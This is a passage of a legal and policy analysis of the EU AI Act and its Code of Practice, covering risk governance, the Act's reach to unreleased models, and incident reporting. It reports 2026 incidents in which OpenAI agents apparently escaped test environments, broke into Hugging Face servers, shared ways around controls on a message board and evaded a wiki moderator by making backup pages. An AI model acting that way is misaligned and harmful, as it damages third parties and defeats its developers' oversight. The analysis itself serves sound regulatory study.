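| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A specific committee of the board, or a suitable independent body | One member of the board |
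| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with managers below them | None |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk work, checking it and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not also run research or products | At least one executive with this task |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate | The board itself reviews the risk work periodically |

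Suppose a research team wants to find out how well a new model can break into computers. The head of research is responsible for the risk and cannot treat it as the safety team's problem. A risk executive, who has no release date to meet, checks whether the test environment is cut off from the internet. Later, internal auditors examine whether the risk executive's staff make such checks in practice, and report to the board. The board's committee reads the report and questions the executives about any concerns. Banks and many industrial companies have long used a similar scheme, called the three lines of defence.

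Its most useful rule for AI companies is probably the one that keeps the risk executive out of research and product development. In 2026, OpenAI employees reportedly sent top executives a warning about unmonitored tests, and someone with no responsibility for releases would have been better placed to weigh it.

But Measure 8.1 does not give the risk executive the power to stop a test. It also does not guarantee that the executive can report directly to the board, since only the person in charge of assurance has to do so. A risk executive could comply fully with the Code while reporting to a chief executive who cares mainly about the release date.

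A company may also choose a different arrangement, provided that the responsibilities are clear and suit its structure, but it then has to persuade the AI Office without relying on the ready-made one. It was unclear how much freedom this left, and on 28 October 2026 the European Commission published guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The guidance concentrates on Measure 8.1 as the part most in need of clarification and includes a detailed checklist for companies. Its legal analysis uses the principle of *effet utile*, under which courts read a rule so that it has a practical effect, to support a demanding reading of the measure, and proportionality to limit that reading. The guidance came almost three months after enforcement began, too late to help with that summer's incidents.

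### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee how resources are allocated to the people with these responsibilities. These include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. Computing power matters because safety tests can compete with training for the same chips. Information may matter more, as it did when OpenAI's leaders restarted tests in July 2026 without knowing about the agents' message board. The Code sets no minimum amounts, so the AI Office would struggle to prove a breach unless the shortage was extreme.

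Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code lists some signs of one. For example, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and employees can challenge decisions about risk. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and managers act appropriately on the reports they receive. The company also does not retaliate against people who take information to the authorities. These indicators are only examples, which makes the measure hard to enforce. The AI Office could ask for the results of a staff survey, but the company would have written the questions.

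### Commitment 4: deciding whether to proceed

Under Commitment 8 somebody is responsible for finding out how dangerous a model is. Commitment 4 concerns what the company does with the answer.

The company must first decide how much risk it will accept (Measure 4.1). It usually does this by setting "tiers", or measurable levels of capability, at least one of which must be above the model's current level. Tiers are compulsory for four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. The company then compares the model with its criteria and leaves a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do and safeguards can fail.

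The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable (Measure 4.2). Otherwise, it must take whatever steps are needed, such as withholding the model, restricting it or withdrawing it from the market. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

The company chooses its own limits, and the Code requires it to justify them. A signatory may update its framework, including the tiers, as long as the framework remains state of the art. It must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. A company could therefore relax a limit shortly before releasing a model, but it would have to explain the change to the regulator in writing. CSET was slightly too optimistic in arguing that fixing the limits beforehand prevents this.

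Commitment 4 does not specify who makes the decision. A chief executive could proceed against the risk executive's advice, and the company would be in breach only if its assessment did not support that decision. The company must, however, describe in its report to the AI Office how it reached the decision. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control, the *Code of Practice* does quite well at identifying people and getting them information. It obliges the company as a whole to stop when the risk is too high, but it gives no particular person the authority to interrupt.

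### OpenAI's board of November 2023 under Measure 8.1

The Code did not exist when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but applying Measure 8.1 to that board gives some idea of what the measure can achieve. Three of the board's six members came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The others were Altman, Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. With roughly 770 employees, OpenAI would almost certainly have been too large for the lighter rules.

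OpenAI would easily have met the ownership requirement. It had senior people in charge of research and products, and would only have needed to put their responsibility for the risks in writing.

Oversight is harder to judge. The board appears to have had no safety committee until May 2024. OpenAI could have argued that the nonprofit's board was a suitable independent body because it sat above the for-profit company that built the models. That argument has some merit, but half of the board's members were running that company.

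OpenAI would probably have failed on support and monitoring. Sutskever jointly led its team for controlling future, much more capable models, but as chief scientist he was also one of the people most responsible for research. OpenAI had other safety teams, but no top executive seems to have been responsible for risk without also being responsible for research or products.

It would probably have failed on assurance too, since it appears to have had no internal audit of its safety work. An auditor who reported to the directors could have made a real difference if Toner is right that Altman kept information from the board, because the directors would have had a source other than the chief executive. They might then have confronted Altman earlier, or found that their suspicions were wrong. If they had still dismissed him, they might at least have had findings to show the staff.

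The Code would not have helped them after that, because it has no rules on who may dismiss a chief executive, what explanation the board owes employees, or what happens if the company refuses to accept the decision.

It also does not address directors' conflicts of interest. The risk executive may not run research or products, but Measure 8.1 does not apply the same restriction to members of the board's risk committee. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could all have sat on that committee. Outside directors can also have conflicts. D'Angelo, for example, ran Quora, which had its own chatbot app, Poe.

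The Code's largest omission is that the risk arrangements it requires of companies do not address the leverage of investors and staff, which forced OpenAI's board to back down. OpenAI could have met every condition in Measure 8.1 on the Friday its board dismissed Altman and still have announced his return the following Tuesday.

Defenders of the Code can fairly reply that it is meant to manage the risks of AI models, and that disputes over who runs a company belong to company law. But a board that loses such a dispute may also lose its ability to oversee anything, including systemic risk.

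### Missing rules: suitability and personal liability

EU banking law also uses the phrase "management body in its supervisory function", but it demands more of the people on that body than the Code does. Bank directors must have the reputation, knowledge and experience to be suitable for the job, and supervisors check this and can act against those who fall short. An AI company can appoint anyone to its risk committee, including people who know little about AI or owe their careers to the chief executive.

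Bank regulators can also fine individual managers or ban them from the industry, but the AI Act's fines for breaching Article 53 or 55 fall on the company. An executive who ignores a warning may lose a bonus or job if the company chooses, but faces no personal penalty under these rules.

A smaller difference might matter as much in practice. A bank in the EU may not remove its head of risk management without the board's prior approval. The Code has no equivalent rule, so a chief executive can dismiss a troublesome risk executive as easily as any other.

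Copying these rules into the Code would not have been enough, because a voluntary code cannot give anyone the legal power to reject an unsuitable director or fine a careless one. EU lawmakers would have to put that power in the Act.

### What companies have built

OpenAI published its main response, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) described it as an explanation of how the company's safety practices align with the Code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The older Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, remained the foundation. The new framework is organised much like the Code's safety chapter, and its risk tiers cover the four risks for which the Code requires tiers. Its section on allocating responsibility for risk management takes up about one page of roughly twenty.

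According to Tech Jack Solutions, a website for compliance staff, the framework assigns oversight of systemic risk under the AI Act to OpenAI Ireland Limited, while another company in the group, OpenAI OpCo LLC, handles the duties under California's law. If this is correct, European regulators have a company in the EU to deal with, which is convenient for both regulators and OpenAI. It is less clear that the arrangement is good governance, because OpenAI makes its main decisions about training and testing in the United States, and the directors of an Irish subsidiary could struggle to find out about a dangerous test there, let alone stop it. Measure 8.1 does not specify which company in a group should have the oversight committee.

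The framework appeared at about the time OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet during training. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that the company had again set out how its work fitted the Code. The events of those two months are better evidence about OpenAI's internal governance than either the framework or the later statement. They suggest that having a document about responsibility did not ensure that news of a problem reached the people responsible.

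In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot is a form of external assurance as the Code uses the term, and it is more structured than the six days that outside researchers spent at OpenAI in the summer. However, it mainly covers the models and the systems around them, while the failures of 2026 also involved how people passed on warnings and who decided what to do about them.

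Internal auditors could examine those matters. Internal audit teams are standard in listed companies and banks, where they check whether the company's controls work and report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how AI developers might create such a team, partly to inform guidance on Commitment 8. The paper finds little evidence that existing checks on these companies go beyond particular models and security certificates to how the companies govern themselves.

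They distinguish three levels of audit. A model-level audit checks, for instance, whether tests for dangerous capabilities measure what they are supposed to. It gives the most direct evidence about a model, but it goes out of date quickly, needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. A system-level audit examines access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit covers who may make or override decisions and how staff escalate concerns. This is the cheapest level, and its findings stay valid longest because these arrangements change slowly.

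The incidents of 2026 are a good reason to audit at the system and governance levels. An auditor at OpenAI that spring could have asked which tests the automated monitors did not cover, and an auditor at Anthropic could have asked who had checked that an outside firm's test environments were offline. Neither question requires much expertise in machine learning. An auditor might still have failed to ask them, since Anthropic itself overlooked the tests during its own security drive.

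Gomez and colleagues also favour auditing different controls at different intervals, with more frequent checks on whatever changes fastest. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss about three releases.

How much access auditors should have is harder to settle. An auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts has to take the company's word for what happens in practice, but one who can read logs and code could leak them. Possible compromises include secure rooms, time limits, and different levels of access for different auditors. The same trade-off affects who should do the audit. An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company but may hesitate to criticise its employer, while an outside firm can criticise more freely but has to be trusted with those secrets. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, with a chief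 audit executive on the company's staff bringing in outside specialists.

The most serious objection concerns independence. Jonas Schuett, an early advocate of internal audit for AI developers whom Gomez and colleagues discuss, recognised that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Internal auditors depend on the board to protect them from executives who dislike their findings. OpenAI's board could not have offered much protection in November 2023, when most of the directors who had dismissed the chief executive lost their seats within the week.

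## Scope: does the AI Act reach models that have not been released?

Most of the AI Act's duties for frontier AI developers depend on a company placing a model on the EU market. The failures of 2026 happened before that, during training and testing, and OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If the Act does not cover such a model, OpenAI did not have to assess its risks or tell the AI Office when the model broke into another company's servers.

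The problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. On 18 September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Such accidents will tend to involve unreleased models, because companies run their most demanding tests before deciding whether to release. For this reason, Küsters called the gap in the Act structural in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an August analysis for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank.

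### When a model counts as being on the market

The Act distinguishes models from AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model together with whatever lets it do something, such as a chat window or permission to run code. ChatGPT is a system that contains GPT models.

Article 3(9) defines "placing on the market" as first making a model or system available on the EU market. Article 3(10) defines "making available" as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

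"Putting into service" applies only to AI systems. Under Article 3(11), it means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, either to a customer or for the provider's "own use in the Union". A company that builds a recruitment tool and uses it only to screen applicants to its Paris office has put the tool into service without selling it.

Researchers use "internal deployment", a term that does not appear in the Act, to mean making a model or system available for use only inside the company that built it. For example, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pre-market research is the experimenting, training and testing that come before a model or system is on the market or in service. The two are easy to distinguish in theory, but the same staff may well do both in one afternoon, by using a prototype to write code (deployment) and measuring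 how well it writes code (testing).

### The arguments for coverage

Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, covers providers who place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there. It also covers providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market, but does not mention putting a model into service. This omission causes much of the difficulty in applying the Act to unreleased models, because the duties that matter most for frontier AI developers, in Articles 53 and 55, concern models rather than systems.

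*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to get around the omission. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He argues, among other things, that a commercial activity need not be a sale, so a company that gives its European staff a model to work with might already be making it available on the market. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines lend this some support, since their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for "internal processes". But Pistillo himself has doubts about this argument. It would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and few people would call a company's own office a market.

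His better argument relies on recital 97 and runs as follows:

1. A company builds its new model into an agent that can run code and use other tools.
2. It gives the agent to staff in the EU for their daily work, which puts a system into service for the company's own use.
3. Recital 97 provides that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
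4. Articles 53 and 55 therefore apply to the model, although no customer has ever used it.

Pistillo also points to an odd result of the opposite view. The Act would cover an internal tool built on a weak, specialised model, but not one built on the company's most capable model.

A separate argument is that the duties begin before release. The Code of Practice has signatories assess and reduce systemic risk along a model's whole lifecycle, including development. *Generally Speaking* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the Commission considers this lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run, the stage in which a model learns from most of its data. In September 2026 the Commission told Soares that the duties last from that run until the model's retirement. Article 52 fits this view because it gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that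 a model will cross the computation threshold for systemic risk, and a provider can learn this before training ends. The view also makes practical sense, because a duty to reduce risks would come too late to affect how the company trained the model if it began only at release.

However, the lifecycle argument applies only to models that the Act covers. It concerns a company's obligations while developing a model that it later releases. Pistillo distinguishes this from the question of whether the Act covers a model that the company never releases.

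### The exemptions for research and testing

The Act's text also supports the view that unreleased models fall outside its scope. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Under Recital 97, the duties should apply once a model is on the market, but not to a company's own model used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

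If the exclusion has conditions, a model that doesn't meet them is presumably covered. An agent that writes most of the code for a company's products could easily count as essential to those products, but a prototype that a few researchers are trying out probably would not.

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built and put to use for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes this exemption narrow. If a company plans to use what it learns from a prototype in its next commercial model, science is not the prototype's only purpose. Recital 25 also treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research, but the Act defines neither.

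To distinguish scientific research from product development, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH has lighter rules for scientific research carried out under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it treats research aimed at developing products as a separate category. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would be science, while improving the training methods for the next commercial model would be product development. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. A discovery made out of curiosity can also end up in a product a year later.

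Article 2(8) is a bigger obstacle to coverage. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it is on the market or in service. The purpose need not be scientific, so ordinary commercial testing qualifies. The European Commission likewise writes in its public FAQ that research, development and prototyping before release fall outside the Act.

That answer is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that the duties start with pre-training. The two may be consistent if the Act covers a model before release only when the company later releases it. Under that reading, a company testing a prototype in March would not know whether it had any duties until it decided in September whether to release the model. It could also avoid the duties altogether by keeping its best model for its own use.

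Article 2(8), as adopted in 2024, does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI's tests probably do not count as such testing, even though its agents reached the live internet. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system, and OpenAI was trying to run its tests inside a laboratory.

There are good reasons to exempt research. Universities and start-ups experiment with many models that they will never sell, and most prototypes harm nobody. The EU also has a weaker claim to regulate a test that an American company runs in America on a model that nobody in Europe can use. But product law can usually exempt prototypes because a faulty one endangers only the people in the workshop, whereas an AI agent with internet access can harm people anywhere.

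### Pistillo's reconciliation and its weak points

Pistillo proposes reconciling these provisions by treating deployment of any kind, internal or external, as the dividing line. Until a company uses a model in a working system, Article 2(8) exempts its research and testing. After that, the Act applies unless the model exists purely for science, in which case Article 2(6) exempts it. This reading is attractive because it leaves experiments alone and covers models in practical use. Pistillo proposed it before the incidents of 2026, so he did not tailor it to them. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, reached a similar conclusion after the Hugging Face breach and warned companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope.

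The main weakness of Pistillo's argument is that it relies heavily on recital 97, and a recital cannot override the Act's articles. Pistillo uses this principle himself to reject a broad research exemption suggested by another recital, and a court could use it against his argument. If EU lawmakers had wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models put into service internally, they could have said so in Article 2(1), as they did for systems.

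Another difficulty is that Article 3(11) requires own use "in the Union", so a company could avoid it by keeping a prototype away from its European staff. Pistillo falls back on Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, such as research results sent to colleagues in Dublin. This argument works better for systems than for models, because sending a result to Dublin does not obviously put the underlying model on the market.

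The line between testing and use may also be too unclear to enforce, since a company could describe a long internal rollout as a test. Pistillo himself leaves open whether Article 2(8) exempts all training or only some of it.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares interviewed, thought that experts had yet to agree on whether the AI Office can use its powers over a model that a company has not finished testing. That seems right, since the Act's literal text favours the narrow view for models that a company is only testing, while Pistillo's view is strongest for models that staff already rely on.

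### The Hugging Face case under each reading

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the two models involved in the breach as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had apparently already released, and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI's technical report attributes the "broadest confirmed role" to the unreleased model.

| When the duties begin | GPT-5.6 Sol | The unreleased prototype |
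|---|---|---|
| On release | The Act applies | The Act does not apply |
| When the company puts the model to work internally | The Act applies | The Act applies if staff in the EU were already using it for more than tests or pure science |
| With the large pre-training run | The Act applies | Unclear, unless it is a version of a released model |

Sol is the easier case. If it was on the EU market by July, all the duties in Articles 53 and 55 applied to it, including the duty to report serious incidents. Article 2(8) would not help OpenAI, since it exempts only testing before release. OpenAI could object that the version it was testing, with safeguards off, was not the product it sold. But according to Arnold and Llerena, the missing safeguards were classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity, and removing a filter around a model does not obviously make it a different model. On the Commission's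 view, further work on Sol would also still be part of its lifecycle.

Readings of the Act differ on the prototype. Küsters concluded that the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts tests before release and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. However, he treats the case as one about an unreleased model and does not consider Sol. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers quoted by Euronews also thought the research exemption put testing beyond the Act's reach.

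On Pistillo's reading, the answer depends on facts about OpenAI that outsiders do not have. If some of the few staff who used the prototype were in Europe and used it for product work before the tests, OpenAI had already put it into service and could no longer rely on Article 2(8). If they were all in San Francisco, or were only running experiments, his argument probably fails.

The Commission's view raises a different factual question, which is whether the prototype shared a pre-training run with a released model. Companies often make several models from one run. If the prototype did share one, the Commission could treat it as another version of the released model. If it came from its own run and OpenAI never meant to release it, the lifecycle argument would not apply, because the prototype would not be part of any released model's lifecycle.

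*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, October 2026) argued that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones might not be. For example, if the prototype had acted without Sol, the AI Office would have had to establish that the Act covers unreleased models before it could insist on a report. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, so nobody has had to test the point.

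Even if the Act covers unreleased models, the AI Office might not be able to do much about them. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a company cannot withdraw a model it never released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators should specify what else they could demand, potentially including limits on internet access until a company fixes its safety problems.

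### The Commission's position since the incidents

The Commission has mostly insisted that the existing law is enough. In September a spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agreed that the powers exist and asked for more staff and political backing for the AI Office. But the powers he listed were for restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which leaves open whether the Act reaches models that have not been released.

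The AI Office has acted as though testing is within its authority. It sent advanced AI developers requests for information that covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, Constantin reported. This is only weak evidence of its legal position, because the companies' released models would be reason enough to ask. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month. A formal case about the prototype would probably force the Commission to say how far it thinks Article 2 extends.

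Küsters had asked it in August to clarify how companies should report accidents in pre-market tests, whether through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated mechanism. No such clarification or proposal to amend Article 2 seems to have followed. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July, but lawyers were still arguing about the Act's scope in September and October.

Some of the pressure for new law has instead focused on liability, meaning who pays for the damage. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) described renewed calls for EU legislation after the proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn. The debate extends to harm caused during testing. A liability law could let a company like Hugging Face claim compensation whether or not the model was on the market. The EU's existing Product Liability Directive is an uncertain substitute. Gori noted that it lets a manufacturer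 argue that a product left its control against its will, and a developer would argue roughly the same about an escaped agent. He asked whether that should be enough, or whether someone should examine what the company had done to prevent the escape.

### Naming internal use in the law

California avoided much of this dispute because its Transparency in Frontier AI Act explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. That duty applies whether or not a model is on the market. EU lawmakers could do something similar by adding a few words to Article 2(1).

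*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) suggests that this would solve only part of the problem. The paper compares the AI Act and its Code with the laws of California and New York and a bill in the US Congress, and identifies three gaps, including uncertain scope. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers internal deployment, for much the same reasons as Pistillo. They also found that wording which mentions internal use can still be vague, because California and New York leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The federal bill provides no means of enforcement until a company releases a system externally.

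The rules also leave a gap because they require compliance checks at particular moments, while internal systems change all the time. A company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools whenever it likes, because it has no customers to consider. The European rules require a new risk assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the provider judges what is material. That judgment can be difficult. OpenAI's agents, for example, became more dangerous as a group because their message board let them share ways around the controls, although no one had released a new version of the model.

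The last gap is in what regulators know about internal models. Users, researchers and journalists notice when a released product misbehaves, but only the company can see what an internal model is doing. A regulator may not know the model exists, and so may not know what to ask about. The Code requires a company to submit a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For an internal model, the main document is the company's general safety framework. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing begins. Küsters makes a similar comparison with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations.

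Even if a law covers internal models, their accidents may go unreported. Arnold and Llerena write that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident so narrowly that the Hugging Face breach may not qualify, since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

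## Disclosure: model reports and serious incidents

If the AI Act covers a model, the provider has to disclose information about it when releasing it and after any serious incident involving it. The AI Office learns the most, businesses that build on the model learn less, and the public learns very little.

### Who learns what

The table shows what a provider that follows the Code of Practice owes to each audience.

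| Audience | About a model | About a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | A detailed Model Report by the time of release; technical documentation on request | An initial report within 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report |
| Businesses that build on the model | Documentation of what it can and cannot do; answers to further questions, normally within 14 days | Nothing |
| The public | A summary of the training data; in some cases, summaries of the company's safety framework and Model Report | Nothing |

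There are good reasons to tell the regulator more than the public. A report on how far a model can help someone build a weapon, and on where its safeguards fail, would help people who want to misuse the model. Businesses mainly need to know how the model will behave in their products. For example, a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on an OpenAI model can ask about the model's limitations. But if the same model then helps to break into another company's computers, the *Code of Practice* does not require OpenAI to tell the bank.

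Companies largely decide how much the public learns. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory has to publish summaries of its safety framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### The Model Report and the reasons for proceeding

Commitment 7 of the Code requires a Model Report for each model with systemic risk that a signatory places on the market. The report covers how the company built the model, which risks it found, how it tested for them and what safeguards it added. For each relevant test, the company must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what it asked the model and how the model responded. This lets the AI Office check whether the company's summary matches the model's behaviour. If no independent outsider took part in the testing,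 the company must also justify that.

Measure 7.2 is the most relevant to internal governance. It requires the company to put three things in writing:

- why it considers the model's risks acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how it decided to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

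The list of conditions may be the most useful of these, because it commits the company in advance. If a company releases a model on the grounds that it cannot break into a well-defended network without an expert's help, the report should say that a break-in without such help would undermine the justification. If the model later manages one, the company has to update the report and will find it hard to argue that the result does not matter.

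A company can more easily be evasive in its account of the decision. Measure 7.2 does not expressly require it to say who made the decision or record any objections. If these duties had applied to OpenAI's reported one-week safety review of GPT-4o, the company would have had to explain why it considered the risks acceptable and describe the resources its testers had. The AI Office could then have asked why a week was enough. But OpenAI could probably have left out any complaints from the testers.

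A company must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, but it does not have to wait for the Office to approve the report. The AI Office may therefore first read it on the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the company must immediately send an interim version that contains its reasons for proceeding. The company must send any later update within five business days of confirming it. For its most capable models on the market, it must normally provide an update at least every six months.

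A company does not write a Model Report for a model it never releases, but the AI Office may still learn something about that model from the reports on released ones. The report on a released model has to describe how the company plans to develop it over the next six months and how the company's more advanced models may differ. It also covers any use of the model to build, oversee or test other models. The AI Office could learn from this that a much stronger model was coming, but not what that model had done in recent tests.

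### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate, they must also inform national authorities.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

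- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition of a serious incident depends on the harm caused, not on how alarming the model's behaviour was. Companies therefore have to report misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, only if it leads to one of the listed harms, although Euronews (2026) described misalignment itself as reportable. If a model deceived its developers for a month without causing any of these harms, the deception would not meet the definition.

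The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, and that industry had widely criticised this. The Commission has drafted guidance on the definition, but for separate duties that apply to high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. Under the draft, for example, companies should consider how long environmental damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible, according to another law firm, Freshfields.

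The draft may also be poorly suited to the incidents of 2026. According to a critique published by Tech Policy Press, the draft assumes that a single AI system fails once and causes a single harm. When thousands of agents work together, each may do something trivial, and the harm may come only from the combination of their actions.

### Deadlines and contents

The Act does not specify how many days "without undue delay" allows. The deadlines of two and 15 days, which Nolan mistakenly attributed to Article 55, come from Commitment 9 of the Code. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, is bound only by the Act's vaguer standard.

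| What the model led to | Initial report due within | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

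The Code therefore sets a reporting deadline for a kind of event that the Act does not list, but it also provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own terms. A company's lawyers could argue that a break-in has to be reported only if it also causes a harm the Act lists, such as serious harm to property. The argument is weaker for a breach as serious as the one at Hugging Face, which Bastians and Herbosch considered reportable, but a company could still use it to dispute whether smaller intrusions must be reported.

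The initial report covers seven points: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any actions the company recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis can follow later, as can any related patterns the company has noticed, including near misses. The company may leave gaps at first if it records what it does not yet know.

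Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that its model took part in a serious cyberattack. Its initial report is due by 6 March. If the incident is still unresolved, an update is due by 3 April, and further updates must follow at least every four weeks. If the company resolves the incident on 10 April, its final report is due by 9 June. An incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm where possible and dealt with the related risks. The company initially judges whether it has done this. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

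The Commission published a template for serious incident reports in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal was surprised that the form had no clear field for whether a report was initial, intermediate or final. The firm expected reporting to take considerable effort, but also to improve companies' internal governance by making them collect evidence before it disappears.

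### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents began posting on DseWiki, the German programmers' site, on 24 May 2026, according to a timeline by Willison. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. In response to the moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, and a last burst followed on 1 and 2 July.

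The public learned of this on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. It said it had treated the breach at Hugging Face as a security incident and followed its usual procedure for those, but had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already published as research.

OpenAI complained that no reporting standard existed. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the company had signed one, the Code, but accepted that the wiki incident did not fit neatly into any of its categories. That seems right, since nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and the agents did not need to break into a site that anyone can edit. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found no published evidence of a breach of fundamental-rights obligations and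 thought that filling a dormant wiki with chatter fell far short of serious harm to property. The best counterargument is that the definition of a serious incident includes indirect harm. If advice that agents exchanged on the wiki had later helped others to attack a company, the incident might have qualified, but OpenAI denies that the wiki had anything to do with Hugging Face.

On 7 September, when asked about the wiki, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied, "We have indeed received an incident report" (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). Most news outlets took him to mean a report about the wiki. On 18 September, however, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. It remains uncertain whether there was a report on the wiki. Given the question, Regnier's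 reply suggests there was, but Euractiv follows the Commission closely and had been in touch with it that week.

If OpenAI did report the wiki, it probably went further than the law required. Hennis plausibly suggested that it would have done so because it had just said publicly that its industry needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the definition would have looked bad, and because under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. If OpenAI did not report it, the company was applying its own distinction between security incidents and misalignment, and the AI Office would have struggled to prove a breach.

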